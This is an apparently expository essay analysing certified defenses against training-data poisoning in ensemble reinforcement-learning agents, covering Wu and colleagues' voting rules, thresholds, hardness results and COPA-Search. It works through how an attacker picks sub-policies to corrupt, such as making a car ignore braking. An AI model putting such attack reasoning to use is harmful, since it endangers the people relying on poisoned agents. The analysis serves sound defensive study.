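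Wu and colleagues give two possible reasons why sub-policies disagree. Somebody may have poisoned the data, or the state may be intrinsically difficult, so that sub-policies with slightly different training data choose different actions. They note that agents naturally encounter difficult states during play. They don't discuss a third possibility, that two actions are about equally good, in which case a split vote is harmless.

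The vote count alone can't show whether an attacker changed any votes. A vote of 10, 9 and 1 may be the result of training on clean data. The clean vote may instead have been 19, 0 and 1, and an attacker moved nine sub-policies from action 1 to action 2, one too few to change the agent's action. Or the clean vote may have been 0, 19 and 1, and an attacker made the agent take action 1 by corrupting ten sub-policies.

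Like the threshold, the possible action set works in both directions, so if the developer's data are within K trajectories of the clean data, the clean agent's action must be in the set that the developer computes from the observed votes. With votes of 10, 9 and 1, the developer cannot prove that a clean agent would have taken action 1 rather than action 2, but the set still rules out action 3 unless the poisoning size is at least seven.

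A developer could also check which sub-policies dissent. If the same few dissent in many states, the parts of the data they were trained on deserve a closer look. This check gives weak evidence either way, since those parts may just contain poor recordings, and an attack aimed at one rare state may not produce this pattern.

A unanimous vote has a high threshold, so it is hard to overturn even when the chosen action is wrong. The sub-policies may all have learned the same mistake from the same kind of data, and the formula would then certify that mistake.

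A bottleneck state often comes straight after states on which the sub-policies agreed. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with six sub-policies, two actions and eight successive states. The per-state thresholds are 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2, 2 and 0. On the last state the vote is tied three to three, and action 1 wins only because it has the lower number. On each of the seven earlier states, at least five of the six sub-policies voted for action 1. If the agent also counted those votes when acting on the last state, it would be harder to make it switch from action 1.

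## Compute the same for a vote over a fixed number of recent steps

Under the fixed-window vote, the agent does count earlier votes, since it adds up the votes on the last W states. Near the start of an episode there are fewer than W states to count, so at step t, counting from 0, the window holds

w = min(W, t + 1)

states. Write N_a for the number of votes action a received over those states. The agent takes the action with the largest N_a, and the usual fixed order settles ties. If W is 1, this is the per-state vote again.

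This rule assumes that good actions carry over from one step to the next, which Wu and colleagues call temporal continuity. The assumption suits Freeway, but Breakout often requires the paddle to reverse, and Highway, the driving simulator in their experiments, requires quick reactions to changing traffic. In those two environments, some of the votes in the window are based on conditions that have since changed.

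### A corrupted sub-policy votes W times

A corrupted sub-policy controls w of the uw votes in the window, so its share is 1/u however long the window is. If no sub-policy changes its vote across the states in the window, the margin and the damage each corrupted sub-policy can do both grow by a factor of w, and the threshold does not change. The window raises a threshold only if the sub-policies agreed more on the earlier states than on the current one, or if different sub-policies dissented on different states.

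To measure the damage, let a be the agent's action, b a rival, and v_i(a) the number of states in the window on which sub-policy i voted for a. An attacker who corrupts sub-policy i to promote b does best by making it vote for b on every state. Action a then loses v_i(a) votes and b gains w − v_i(b), so the margin shrinks by

h_i = v_i(a) + w − v_i(b)

This number is the sub-policy's swing. It is 2w for a sub-policy that voted for a throughout, and 0 for one that voted for b throughout. When w is 1, the possible swings are 2, 1 and 0, which match the three cases of the per-state vote.

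### Sort the swings and add them up

Theorem 1 in the paper by Wu and colleagues turns the swings into a tolerable poisoning threshold:

1. For one rival b, compute the corrected margin δ_b = N_a − N_b − 1[b < a]. As before, the last term is 1 if b wins ties against a.
2. Compute all u swings against b and sort them from largest to smallest.
3. Add them in that order for as long as the sum stays at or below δ_b. The number of swings added is the number of corrupted sub-policies that a's lead over b can withstand.
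4. Do the same for every other rival and keep the smallest number.

Written as a formula, with h^(1) for the largest swing, h^(2) for the next and so on, this is

K̄ = min over b of max { p : h^(1) + … + h^(p) ≤ δ_b }

The proof is that whichever K sub-policies the attacker corrupts, the margin falls by at most the sum of their swings, which can't exceed the sum of the K largest swings. The calculation takes little compute. For Freeway, with three actions and 50 sub-policies, it amounts to sorting two lists of 50 numbers at each step.

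The example with six sub-policies and eight states shows the effect. The first three rows of the table list the action each sub-policy votes for. Wu and colleagues give the votes and the thresholds for state 7, and the other thresholds follow from the two formulas.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Swing on state 7 (W = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-policies 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 each |
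| Sub-policies 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 each |
| Sub-policy 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Threshold, per-state vote | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | |
| Threshold, fixed window, W = 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |

At state 7, the window covers states 1 to 7, and action 1 leads by 36 votes to 6. Action 1 also wins ties, so the corrected margin is 30. The two largest swings total 28, which is within the margin, but adding a third brings the total to 42, which exceeds it. The threshold is therefore 2. Corrupting sub-policies 0 and 1 leaves action 1 ahead by 22 to 20, while corrupting sub-policy 2 as well puts action 2 ahead by 27 to 15. Without the window, corrupting one sub-policy would have been enough to change the chosen action.

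The window lowers the threshold on state 4 from 3 to 2. All six sub-policies vote for action 1 there, so the per-state vote can withstand three corrupted ones. The window also counts sub-policy 5's dissenting vote on state 3, which makes the totals 29 to 1. Each corrupted sub-policy can shift the margin by 10, so three can overcome the margin of 28. The window is still worthwhile against an attacker who looks for the weakest step, because it raises the lowest threshold over the eight states from 0 to 2.

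The threshold also depends on the length of the window. On state 7, it is 1 for windows of two to five states and rises to 2 at six states.

Under the per-state vote, it made no difference which supporters of the leading action the attacker corrupted. With a window, the most consistent supporters are the most valuable targets. Corrupting sub-policies 3, 4 and 5 produces a 21 to 21 tie, which action 1 wins, but corrupting any other set of three changes the action.

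### A simpler formula, and what it loses

A simpler method is to assume that each corrupted sub-policy shifts the margin by the full 2w, divide the smallest corrected margin by 2w, and round down. Wu and colleagues prove that this gives a valid threshold (Corollary 10), but they also show that it can be too low. In their example, three sub-policies vote over a window of five states. Each votes for action 1 on the first four states and for action 2 on the fifth, so action 1 leads by 12 to 3. The simpler method gives 9/10, which rounds down to 0. But corrupting one sub-policy can shift the margin by only 4 + 5 − 1 = 8, because each sub-policy has already voted for action 2 once. Action 1 would still lead by 8 to 7, and the true threshold is 1.

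The gap can be larger with more sub-policies. Suppose 50 of them vote 40 to 10 for action 1 on each of five states, which gives a per-state threshold of 15. If the same ten dissent every time, the totals are 200 to 50, the other forty have swings of 10, and the threshold is still 15. If a different ten dissent on each state, every sub-policy dissents once, every swing is 8, and the threshold is 18. The simple formula gives 15 in both cases. So a window can raise the threshold when dissent is spread across the sub-policies, but not when the same minority always dissents.

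Wu and colleagues prove that nobody can improve on Theorem 1 using the votes alone (Proposition 2). The proof uses the same memorising learner as before, but each forged trajectory now contains every state in the window, each paired with the attacker's action and an infinite reward. In the example with six sub-policies, three such trajectories, aimed at sub-policies 0, 1 and 2, change the action on state 7.

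One forged trajectory is thus enough to control a sub-policy's votes on the whole window, so an attack on seven states takes no more trajectories than an attack on one, at least against this learner. With a neural network, changing a sub-policy's choice on seven states is presumably harder than on one, but the threshold does not account for that.

### The guarantee covers the recorded states

The certificate compares the clean and poisoned agents on the same sequence of states. Wu and colleagues obtain this sequence by letting their trained agent play an episode, and they compute a threshold at each step. A poisoned agent might have acted differently earlier in the episode, and its window would then contain different states.

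This limits the certificate more than it does under the per-state vote, where a threshold holds for a state however the agent reached it. With a window, a threshold holds only for a particular sequence of states. Suppose the threshold is 1 at step 5 and 3 at step 7, and an attacker with a budget of 2 makes the chicken wait at step 5. Even if the game is in the same state at step 7 as it would have been without the attack, the agent reached it through a different state at step 6. The developer never counted the votes on that state, so the threshold of 3 doesn't apply.

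In a deterministic game, the developer can close this gap for small budgets. If the threshold at step 0 is at least the attacker's budget K, the attacker can't change the first action, so the poisoned agent reaches the same second state, and the same argument applies there. The threshold at step t therefore holds for the poisoned agent's actual run only for budgets up to the lowest threshold so far. In the example with six sub-policies, that minimum is 2, so an attacker with a budget of 2 can't change any of the eight actions. For larger budgets, the developer has to follow the other paths the agent might take, as the bound on the return over a whole episode does. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* also gives separate guarantees for the action at a given state and for the expected return.

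If the game has random elements, the states in the window can differ from run to run even without an attack, so a threshold from one recorded run applies only to the states in that run.

The window also gives less protection at the start of an episode. At step 0 it holds only one state, so the first action is as easy to change as under the per-state vote, whatever W is. If the sub-policies split three to three on the opening state instead of on state 7, one corrupted sub-policy could change the first action and, through it, the rest of the episode. A developer whose agent always starts from the same state can check the vote on that state in advance.

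### Old votes delay a needed change

In the example with three sub-policies, all three vote for action 2 on the current state, but the agent still takes action 1. If they keep voting for action 2, action 1 still leads by 9 to 6 one step later, and action 2 wins on the step after that. With a window of five states, the agent therefore switches two steps after the sub-policies unanimously do, and with seven states it switches three steps after. The threshold of 1 in this example protects an action that none of the sub-policies would now choose.

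In their appendix, Wu and colleagues exclude this problem by defining a bottleneck state as one on which the sub-policies disagree but the best action is the same as on the previous states. Counting old votes helps in exactly that case, but you can't tell from the votes whether the best action has stayed the same. In the example with six sub-policies, one votes for action 2 on states 5 and 6, and three do on state 7. That could be a passing confusion or the start of a change the agent should make.

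The delay appeared in Highway experiments with 50 sub-policies trained by DQN. When a window of four steps replaced the per-state vote, the agent changed its action at about 26% of steps instead of 55.5%, and its return fell by more than half.

### Forcing a particular action

To force a particular action, the attacker must move it ahead of every rival by corrupting a single set of sub-policies. In the per-state vote, each sub-policy votes for one action, so counting votes is enough. Over a window of recent steps, a sub-policy may vote for several actions, so the best sub-policies to corrupt against one rival may be poor choices against another.

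Wu and colleagues get around this by treating each rival separately (Theorem 5). For a budget of K, they put the target action into the possible action set if, against every rival, the K largest swings add up to more than that rival's corrected margin over the target. The resulting set includes every action the attacker can force, but it may also include some the attacker can't, because the K largest swings may belong to different sub-policies for different rivals, and because the attacker may not be able to take enough votes from all the rivals at once. The second problem arises even with a window of one state. In the vote of 10, 9 and 1, this test admits action 3 at too small a budget, as does the shortcut for the per-state vote.

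An exact set would have to settle, for every action, whether some attack within the budget can force it. Wu and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete (Theorem 6). Their proof rewrites a standard hard problem, set cover, as a vote. In set cover, one has a collection of sets and has to decide whether some K of them together contain every element. The translation works like this:

1. Each element becomes an action. Each set becomes a sub-policy that votes at least once for every element in the set.
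2. Extra sub-policies, each supporting a single element, bring every element's total to exactly KW votes. Filler actions, with at most one vote each, take up the votes left over.
3. The attacker wants a further action, b, which starts with no votes and loses ties to the elements.

K corrupted sub-policies can give b at most KW votes, which equals each element's original total. Since b loses ties, it wins only if every element loses at least one vote. The attacker therefore needs K sub-policies whose sets cover all the elements. Corrupting an extra sub-policy is no better than corrupting one whose set contains the same element.

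Suppose there are four elements, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, and a budget of 2. The construction uses a window of 12 states, so each element starts with 24 votes. Corrupting the sub-policies for {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives b 24 votes and leaves every element with 23 or fewer. Corrupting those for {1, 2} and {2, 3} leaves element 4 with 24 votes, and it wins the tie with b. If {2, 4} replaces {3, 4}, no two sets cover all four elements, so the attacker cannot make b win. The test in Theorem 5 still admits b, because the attacker could make b overtake any single element alone.

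An untargeted attack avoids this difficulty because it succeeds as soon as any one rival overtakes the leader. For each rival, every sub-policy then has a single swing, and sorting the sub-policies by swing shows which are best to corrupt.

### Does the hardness protect the agent?

Wu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the fixed-window vote is robust, since an attacker can quickly find the smallest untargeted attack but not, in general, the smallest targeted one. This argument is weak for the agents they tested, because their construction needs n + 1 + m²n actions and a window of nm states for n elements and m sets. Even the small puzzle above requires 41 actions. Freeway has three actions and Breakout has four, and the longest fixed window in the experiments was four states.

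With so few actions and such short windows, the exact problem is easy to solve. This follows from the way the votes add up, though Wu and colleagues don't discuss this case. The attacker can group sub-policies that have the same vote counts in the window, and then only has to decide how many to corrupt in each group. Four votes can fall on three actions in 15 ways and on four actions in 35. In Freeway, the attacker therefore has at most 15 numbers to choose, however many sub-policies there are, and the number of combinations grows only polynomially with u.

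The problem stays tractable for long windows if the number of actions is fixed. The attacker can go through the sub-policies one by one and keep a list of the margins that each number of corruptions can produce. With three actions, the target has two rivals, so each entry in the list is a pair of margins. The list grows polynomially with u and W.

Faliszewski and colleagues use the same grouping for ordinary elections. If the number of candidates is fixed, so is the number of possible rankings, and the briber only has to decide how many voters of each kind to bribe and what they should vote for instead. This method works for essentially any election with a fixed number of candidates, as long as the order in which votes arrive doesn't matter. They call its running time disappointing because, although polynomial, it rises very steeply with the number of candidates.

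Faliszewski and colleagues' result on approval voting is the closest parallel to the fixed-window vote. A voter may support several candidates, and a briber can rewrite the whole ballot. They prove that deciding whether a given number of bribes is enough is NP-complete, again by rewriting a covering problem as an election, and their proof needs no ballot with more than three approvals. The same idea should work for an agent with a window of only three states, if each sub-policy can spread its three votes over three actions and the number of actions is unlimited. The difficulty seems to come more from having many actions than from having a long window.

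Approval bribery is easy to solve in two cases. In the first, the briber pays for single approvals instead of whole ballots. An attacker on a fixed-window vote can't choose votes one at a time, because corrupting a sub-policy changes its votes throughout the window. In the second case, the number of bribes is small and fixed, so the briber can try every group of voters of that size. With 50 sub-policies, there are 19,600 groups of three and about 2.1 million groups of five. A computer can check them all by testing whether the target wins when every member of the group votes for it on every state.

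NP-completeness also concerns only the hardest cases and the exact minimum. An attacker who can make a few more forgeries than the minimum could use a rule of thumb, such as repeatedly corrupting the sub-policy that most reduces the remaining gaps. *Swap Bribery* (2009), a paper on the complexity of bribing voters, acknowledges the objection that NP-hardness may be too little protection against dishonest behaviour, but treats NP-hardness as a useful first step. Some hard bribery problems have fast methods that come within a constant factor of the best solution, and others provably do not. Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon (2021), in *Bribery as a Measure of Candidate Success*, found both kinds among elections that choose a committee by approval voting, depending on the voting rule and on the changes the briber may make.

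The hardness is also a problem for the developer, who needs the exact possible action set to show that no attack works, whereas an attacker needs to find only one that does. For an agent with three or four actions, the developer could compute that set with the grouping method and drop the actions that Theorem 5 includes unnecessarily, which would tighten any bound on the return.

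## Check a vote whose window length varies

The developer of a fixed-window agent has to choose the window length W before the agent plays, but old votes help in some states and hinder in others. Wu and colleagues therefore proposed the variable-window vote, in which the agent chooses a new length at every step.

At step t the agent considers each length W from 1 up to a maximum, W_max (or up to t + 1, if it has seen fewer states). It adds up the votes on the last W states and computes the average margin between the top two actions:

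m(W) = (votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up) / W

It then chooses the window length W with the largest m(W) and takes the action that leads over that window. Without the division by W, it would usually choose long windows just because they contain more votes.

This rule removes the delay that old votes caused in the example where three sub-policies all voted for action 1 on four states and for action 2 on the fifth. The average margin is 3 for length 1 and 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.8 for lengths 2 to 5, so the agent uses length 1 and switches to action 2 at once. The agent always follows a unanimous vote on the current state, because no average margin can exceed the number of sub-policies.

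Wu and colleagues set W_max to 5 in their experiments. With 50 sub-policies trained by DQN, the average window length was 2.79 in Freeway, 2.33 in Breakout and 2.23 in Highway. The standard deviation in Freeway was 1.73. Using all five lengths equally often would give 1.41, so the agent presumably used mostly very short and very long windows.

### Changing the window instead of the winner

To attack a vote with a fixed window, an attacker has to change the result within that window. If the window length varies, the attacker can instead make the agent use a different window, without changing the result in the original one.

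This happens in the example with six sub-policies, where the vote on state 7 is tied three to three after seven states on which action 1 had a clear lead. The table gives the average margin for each window length on state 7, with W_max at 8. A minus sign means action 2 leads, but the agent ignores the sign when it compares lengths.

| Corrupted sub-policies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Length used | Action |
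|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2.67 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4 | 4.29 | 4.5 | 8 | 1 |
| Sub-policy 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.29 | 2.5 | 8 | 1 |
| Sub-policies 0 and 1 | −4 | −2 | −1.33 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

With two corrupted sub-policies, action 1 still leads over all eight states, by 26 votes to 22. But its average margin has fallen to 0.5 votes per state, while action 2 now leads by 4 votes on the current state alone. The agent therefore uses a window of length 1 and takes action 2. The threshold is 1, compared with 2 for the fixed window of seven states.

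Here, each corrupted sub-policy lowers the long window's average margin by 2 and raises action 2's margin on the current state by 2.

Over the whole example, the variable-window thresholds are 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The lowest, 1, is better than the per-state vote's 0 and worse than the fixed window's 2.

### A sudden, unanimous change is easy to undo

The ability to react at once also creates a weakness. Wu and colleagues don't discuss it, but it follows from the definition. Suppose 50 sub-policies have all voted to keep driving in four successive states. In the fifth, pedestrians appear and all 50 vote to brake. With W_max at 5, the unpoisoned car brakes.

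Now suppose an attacker corrupts nine of the 50 sub-policies so that they vote to keep driving. On the current state, braking leads by 41 to 9, a margin of 32. Over all five states, driving leads by 209 to 41, an average margin of 33.6. So the agent uses the longer window and keeps driving, even though 41 of its 50 sub-policies want to brake. Under the per-state vote, the attacker would have to corrupt at least 25 to keep the agent driving.

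In general, if all u sub-policies switch together after at least W_max − 1 unanimous states, the attacker can bring back the old action by corrupting more than

u / (W_max + 1)

of them. A larger W_max makes this easier. With W_max at 10 and nine earlier states of unanimous driving, five corrupted sub-policies are enough.

The protection recovers as the old votes leave the window, but too late if the first moment with pedestrians is the one that matters. With W_max at 5, the threshold is 8 on the first state with pedestrians. If the sub-policies keep voting unanimously to brake, it rises to 14, 18 and 22 on the next three states, and then reaches the per-state value.

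A fixed window would delay the braking even without an attack, so the per-state vote is the safest of the three rules in this situation.

### Theorem 3, step by step

Call the agent's action a and the window length it uses W′. To replace a with another action b, an attacker must either make b win over length W′ or make the agent use another length, W*, over which b wins. Theorem 3 in the paper by Wu and colleagues gives a safe number of corrupted sub-policies for each route and takes the smaller of the two.

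1. For the first route, apply the fixed-window formula with W set to W′.
2. For the second route, pick a rival length W* and an action b. Let c be the action with the most votes over W*, apart from b. Let d be any rival of a over W′. The attacker has to raise b's average lead over c above a's average lead over d.
3. Multiply both averages by W*W′ to get whole numbers. With N_a(W) for the votes a received over the last W states, the attacker has to make up a gap of

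   G = W*(N_a(W′) − N_d(W′)) − W′(N_b(W*) − N_c(W*)) + 1[b > a]

The last term is 1 if b ranks after a in the fixed order, because a then wins if the two averages are equal.
4. For each sub-policy, compute g_i, the most that corrupting it could shrink this gap. In the rival window, a vote for b shrinks the gap by W′ and a vote for c widens it by W′. In the original window, a vote for d shrinks it by W* and a vote for a widens it by W*. A vote on a state that lies in both windows counts in both. The attacker chooses the best vote on each state separately.
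5. Sort the g_i from largest to smallest and add them while the sum stays below G. Let L be the number of g_i added. Corrupting any L sub-policies can't close the gap.
6. Repeat for every W*, b and d, and keep the smallest L. The threshold is the smaller of this L and the number from step 1.

For state 7 of the example, W′ is 8. Within that window, action 1 leads by 36 votes and the largest swings are 16 votes each, so the first route gives 2.

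For the second route with W* = 1, the gap is 1 × 36 − 8 × 0 + 1 = 37. Switching a vote from action 1 to action 2 shrinks the gap by 18 on state 7 and by 2 on each earlier state. Sub-policies 0, 1 and 2 can each shrink it by 18 + 7 × 2 = 32, sub-policies 3 and 4 by 14 each, and sub-policy 5 by 8. Corrupting one sub-policy can reduce the gap to 5, and corrupting two can reduce it below zero, so L is 1. Window lengths 2 and 3 also give L = 1, and lengths 4 to 7 give L = 2. The theorem's threshold is 1, and the table shows that this is exact.

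The calculation is manageable. Freeway has three actions, so with W_max at 5 the calculation needs at most 16 sorted lists of 50 numbers at each step, besides those for the first route. Wu and colleagues report that variable-window episodes of up to 1,000 steps took 79 seconds with 50 sub-policies, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single policy. Much of the difference presumably comes from running 50 networks instead of one.

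### Where the threshold is too low

With more than two actions, the theorem can underestimate how many sub-policies the attacker needs. Step 2 fixes c, the runner-up in the rival window, before the attack. The attack may take so many votes from c that a third action becomes the runner-up, which makes b's real margin smaller than the one used in the theorem.

Suppose W_max is 2, and 30 sub-policies all voted for action 1 on the previous state but now give 10 votes each to actions 1, 2 and 3. The window of length 2 has an average margin of 15 and the window of length 1 has a margin of 0, so the agent takes action 1.

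For an attack that promotes action 2 on the current state, the theorem uses action 1 as c. The gap is 31, and corrupting a supporter of action 1 shrinks it by 8, so by the theorem four corruptions might succeed, and the threshold is 3. But switching four supporters of action 1 leaves the current vote at 6, 14 and 10 for actions 1, 2 and 3. Action 2 then leads the new runner-up, action 3, by only 4, while action 1 has an average margin of 7 over the two states, so the agent still takes action 1.

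No other choice of four works either, but five are enough, so the true threshold is 4. If three of the five come from action 1's supporters and two from action 3's, the current vote becomes 7, 15 and 8. Length 1 then has a margin of 7, compared with 6 for length 2.

A developer can recover some of this loss with a small change to the theorem. The proof works when c is any action other than b. Wu and colleagues chose the clean runner-up as c to narrow the difference between their bound and the actual margin, but a developer can compute L for every possible c and keep the largest value before taking the minimum in step 6. In this example, using action 3 as c gives 4, the true threshold. This change multiplies the calculation time by roughly the number of actions.

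The theorem also understates what an attack must do. It requires the rival window to beat only the original one, but the agent compares all the window lengths. An attack could pass this test but fail because a third window, over which action a still leads, has a larger average margin than either.

These simplifications can make the threshold too low but never too high. Breaking ties between window lengths differently from the proof, however, can invalidate the guarantee. The proof assumes that if two lengths have the same average margin, the agent takes whichever of their leading actions ranks first. Many programs would instead default to the shortest length. In the table, lengths 4 and 8 both have an average margin of 0.5 when two sub-policies are corrupted, and action 2 leads over length 4. Length 1 has a higher average margin, so this tie doesn't affect the result. But if lengths 4 and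 8 were the best two, such a program would take action 2 when the theorem guarantees action 1.

### Which actions can the attacker force?

For a targeted attack, the possible action set in Theorem 7 contains the agent's own action, every action that passes the fixed-window test over W′, and every action b whose smallest L is at most K.

The last condition is slightly too loose. Corrupting L sub-policies can't make b win by changing the window, so this condition should add b to the set only when K is greater than L. In the example with six sub-policies and K = 1, Theorem 3 proves that the agent takes action 1, yet the set in Theorem 7 is {1, 2}. The proof of Theorem 7 still works if the condition is L < K, so a developer can use the stricter version.

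In the example with 30 sub-policies, actions 2 and 3 enter the published set at K = 3. The stricter condition delays them to K = 4, and trying every c delays them to K = 5, the smallest K at which an attacker can force either of them.

### The exact threshold is an open problem

Wu and colleagues say that Theorem 3 is not tight, unlike their thresholds for the other two voting rules. They left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can compute an exact answer, and no later paper appears to have settled the question.

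The check is hard because the same corrupted sub-policies have to win several comparisons at once. Action b must beat every other action over the rival window, and that window must have a larger average margin than every other window. Methods for votes among classifiers handle simpler versions of this problem. Mohgaonkar and colleagues treat an attack as a knapsack problem in which the attacker picks one of at most three options for each classifier. Solution time grows with the square of the number of classifiers, but each calculation covers only the margin between two classes.

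*Run-Off Election* comes closer because its two-round vote also gives an attacker more than one way to change the result. Its certificate combines two kinds of bound: how much poisoning it takes for one class to beat another, and how much it takes for two classes to both beat a third. The second kind might help with the changing runner-up, though the paper deals with classification and has no time windows.

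For a small agent, grouping sub-policies that vote alike, as with the fixed window, may already make it possible to compute the exact threshold. With three actions and W_max = 5, a sub-policy can vote in only 3^5 = 243 ways over the longest window, and an integer-programming solver could search for the smallest successful attack. Nobody seems to have tested whether this is fast enough to run at every step.

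## Bound the loss over a whole episode

In a deterministic game, an attacker who can't change any action can't change the return. But once the attacker's budget exceeds the lowest threshold in the episode, the thresholds don't predict the loss well, because a single changed action can lead the agent to states that the clean agent never visited and for which the developer has no thresholds.

An agent with 11 sub-policies plays a game of three moves, using the per-state vote to choose each action. In each state it can go up or wait. Without an attack it goes up three times and earns a return of 3. The votes are 8 to 3, 10 to 1 and 7 to 4 in favour of going up, so an attacker must corrupt three sub-policies to change the first action, five to change the second and two to change the third.

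Waiting on the third state is the easiest change to cause, and it lowers the return to 2. Waiting on the first state is worse, because it leads to a state that does not appear in the recorded episode, where the sub-policies vote 6 to 5 for going up. An attacker with three corrupted sub-policies can make the agent wait there too, and the return falls to 0.

### Following every branch

Wu and colleagues handle such cases with an algorithm called COPA-Search. For each poisoning size K it computes a number J_K such that

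J_K ≤ J(π̃)

for every aggregated policy π̃ trained on data within K trajectories of the developer's dataset. The game must be deterministic and always start from the same state, so that a sequence of actions fully determines what happens. The search works as follows:

1. Play one episode with the agent as trained. Its return is J_0. At each state, find the smallest K at which the possible action set gains an action. Put that action in a queue sorted by K, along with the states visited so far and the reward earned so far.
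2. Take the smallest K in the queue. For any smaller budget, the bound stays as it was.
3. For every entry with this K, take the new action and play on. At each state reached, follow every action in the possible action set for K, and queue the actions that need a larger budget.
4. When all these branches have ended, set J_K to the lowest return found so far.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the queue is empty or K reaches a chosen limit.

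In the three-move game, if the votes on the remaining states are unanimous, the search gives these results:

| K | New branches | Lowest return so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up, up, up (the clean episode) | 3 |
| 1 | None | 3 |
| 2 | Wait on the third state | 2 |
| 3 | Wait on the first state, then go up or wait on the new state | 0 |

If rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a branch once the branch has earned at least the lowest return found so far, since it can no longer lower the minimum. In this game the search can stop at K = 3, because no return can be below 0. A developer who runs out of time can stop early and keep the bounds for the budgets already completed.

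The pseudocode in the paper has two errors, and both make the agent look safer than it is. First, it queues only the first action added to each state's possible action set. With votes of 10, 9 and 1, it would queue action 2 at K = 1 but never queue action 3 at K = 7. A program should put each state back in the queue with its next new action. Second, the pseudocode records J_K, the bound for K, before following the last branch that opens at K. In the three-move game, it would report 3 for K = 2 and 2 for K = 3, when the correct values are 2 and 0. A program should record J_K only after finishing every branch for K.

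The bound is most useful to a developer who has trusted data now but expects tampering before the final training run, or who wants to compare voting rules. It is less useful if the data may already be poisoned. J_K then also covers the agent that clean data would have produced, but the developer wants to know about the agent at hand. In a deterministic game with a fixed start, the developer can measure that agent's return by playing one episode.

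### Why the episodes are short

If two actions are possible at each of 75 steps, there are 2^75 action sequences, or about 4 × 10^22. Even if a second action is possible at only one step in ten, an episode of 400 steps has 2^40 sequences, about a trillion. Abandoning hopeless branches helps, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that computing a guarantee without assumptions about the game may require exploring every possible state.

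They therefore searched only the first 400 steps of Freeway and the first 75 of Breakout. Highway episodes last 30 steps, so they could search those in full. With 50 DQN-trained sub-policies and the per-state vote, the returns without poisoning were 4 in Freeway, 2 in Breakout and 28.31 in Highway. Wu and colleagues considered short episodes sufficient for comparing training algorithms and voting rules. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* criticises the limit on episode length, giving the defaults as 2,000 steps for Freeway and 600 for Breakout.

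Because rewards in Freeway are never negative, a lower bound on total reward for the first 400 steps also holds for the full 2,000. The bound is weak because it counts no reward from the other 1,600 steps. Multiplying it by five would be wrong, because a poisoned agent might begin the second 400 steps in a position the search never examined.

Merging branches could extend the search. Under the per-state vote, the worst return from a given state onwards depends only on K, the state and the number of steps left, so a program could compute it once and reuse it whenever another branch reaches that state with as many steps left. The published pseudocode doesn't do this. Under a fixed-window vote, two branches can merge only if their previous W − 1 states also match, because the next vote counts those states too.

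### Each branch has its own history

With a windowed vote, thresholds from the recorded episode don't apply to other branches. COPA-Search therefore stores each branch's full sequence of states and counts the votes on those states.

The bound holds for all three voting rules, but it is looser for the windowed ones because their possible action sets include unnecessary actions, which the search also follows.

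Windows also loosen the bound in a way that Wu and colleagues don't discuss. The calculation for step 6 may assume that a corrupted sub-policy votes to wait on the state at step 6, while the calculation for step 7 assumes that it voted to go up on that same state. A real sub-policy has only one vote on each state. The per-state vote has a similar but rarer problem. When a game returns to an earlier state, the search may let the agent act differently on the second visit, although its sub-policies would vote the same way.

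### Games with random elements

Wu and colleagues suggest, but don't test, extending the search to random environments by sampling. At each state, the developer would try the same action many times, collect the highly probable next states, and follow all of them. This needs a simulator that can return to any chosen state. The bound would be probabilistic, because the samples might miss a possible next state.

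The developer needs many samples to find every next state that has a probability of at least 1%. After 300 tries, the chance of having missed a particular one can be as high as 0.99^300, or about 5%. If there are 1,000 such outcomes to find, keeping the chance of missing any of them below 5% takes nearly 1,000 tries for each action at each state.

Rare outcomes are still a problem after that. If the search leaves out outcomes with a total probability of 1% at each step, a 400-step episode has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. The developer would have to set a much lower cut-off for long episodes, which requires more samples and more branches.

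The result would also bound the return in nearly all runs, rather than the average return. Methods based on differential privacy bound the average directly and don't need a deterministic game.

### The attacker must choose one set of victims

For the per-state vote, the set of possible actions at each state is exact, but the bound on the return can be too low. This happens because the search lets the attacker choose new sub-policies to corrupt at every step. Wu and colleagues don't discuss this, but a small example shows it.

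A car is approaching a barrier and has three chances to brake. If it brakes at any of them, the episode ends with a return of 1. If it drives on all three times, it crashes and the return is 0. Three sub-policies vote as follows:

| | First chance | Second chance | Third chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-policy 0 | Brake | Brake | Drive on |
| Sub-policy 1 | Brake | Drive on | Brake |
| Sub-policy 2 | Drive on | Brake | Brake |

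Each vote is 2 to 1 for braking, so corrupting one supporter of braking can change it. With K = 1, driving on is therefore in the possible action set at all three states. The search follows the branch where the car drives on all three times and gives a lower bound of 0.

No attacker with one corrupted sub-policy can cause that crash. Corrupting sub-policy 0 changes the first two votes, but sub-policies 1 and 2 still make the car brake at the third chance. Corrupting sub-policy 1 or 2 also leaves one vote unchanged. The true worst return for K = 1 is 1, the same as without an attack. With K = 2 the attacker can change all three votes, so the bound of 0 is correct.

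The size of the error depends on whether the same sub-policies dissent on every state. Suppose 50 sub-policies vote 30 to 20 on every state, and the leading action wins ties. Changing the outcome on one state requires corrupting six supporters of the leading action. If the same 30 support it on every state, six of them can change every outcome, and the search makes no error of this kind. If a random 30 support it on each state, any given set of six can change the outcome on only about 4% of states, and a given set of ten on about 65%.

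### Collective certificates

Levine and Feizi's certificates for single images also assume that the attacker can corrupt different voters for each image. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates the maximum number of predictions that a single attack could change. Subtracting this number from the size of the test set gives a *collective certificate*, the number of predictions that are guaranteed to stay the same.

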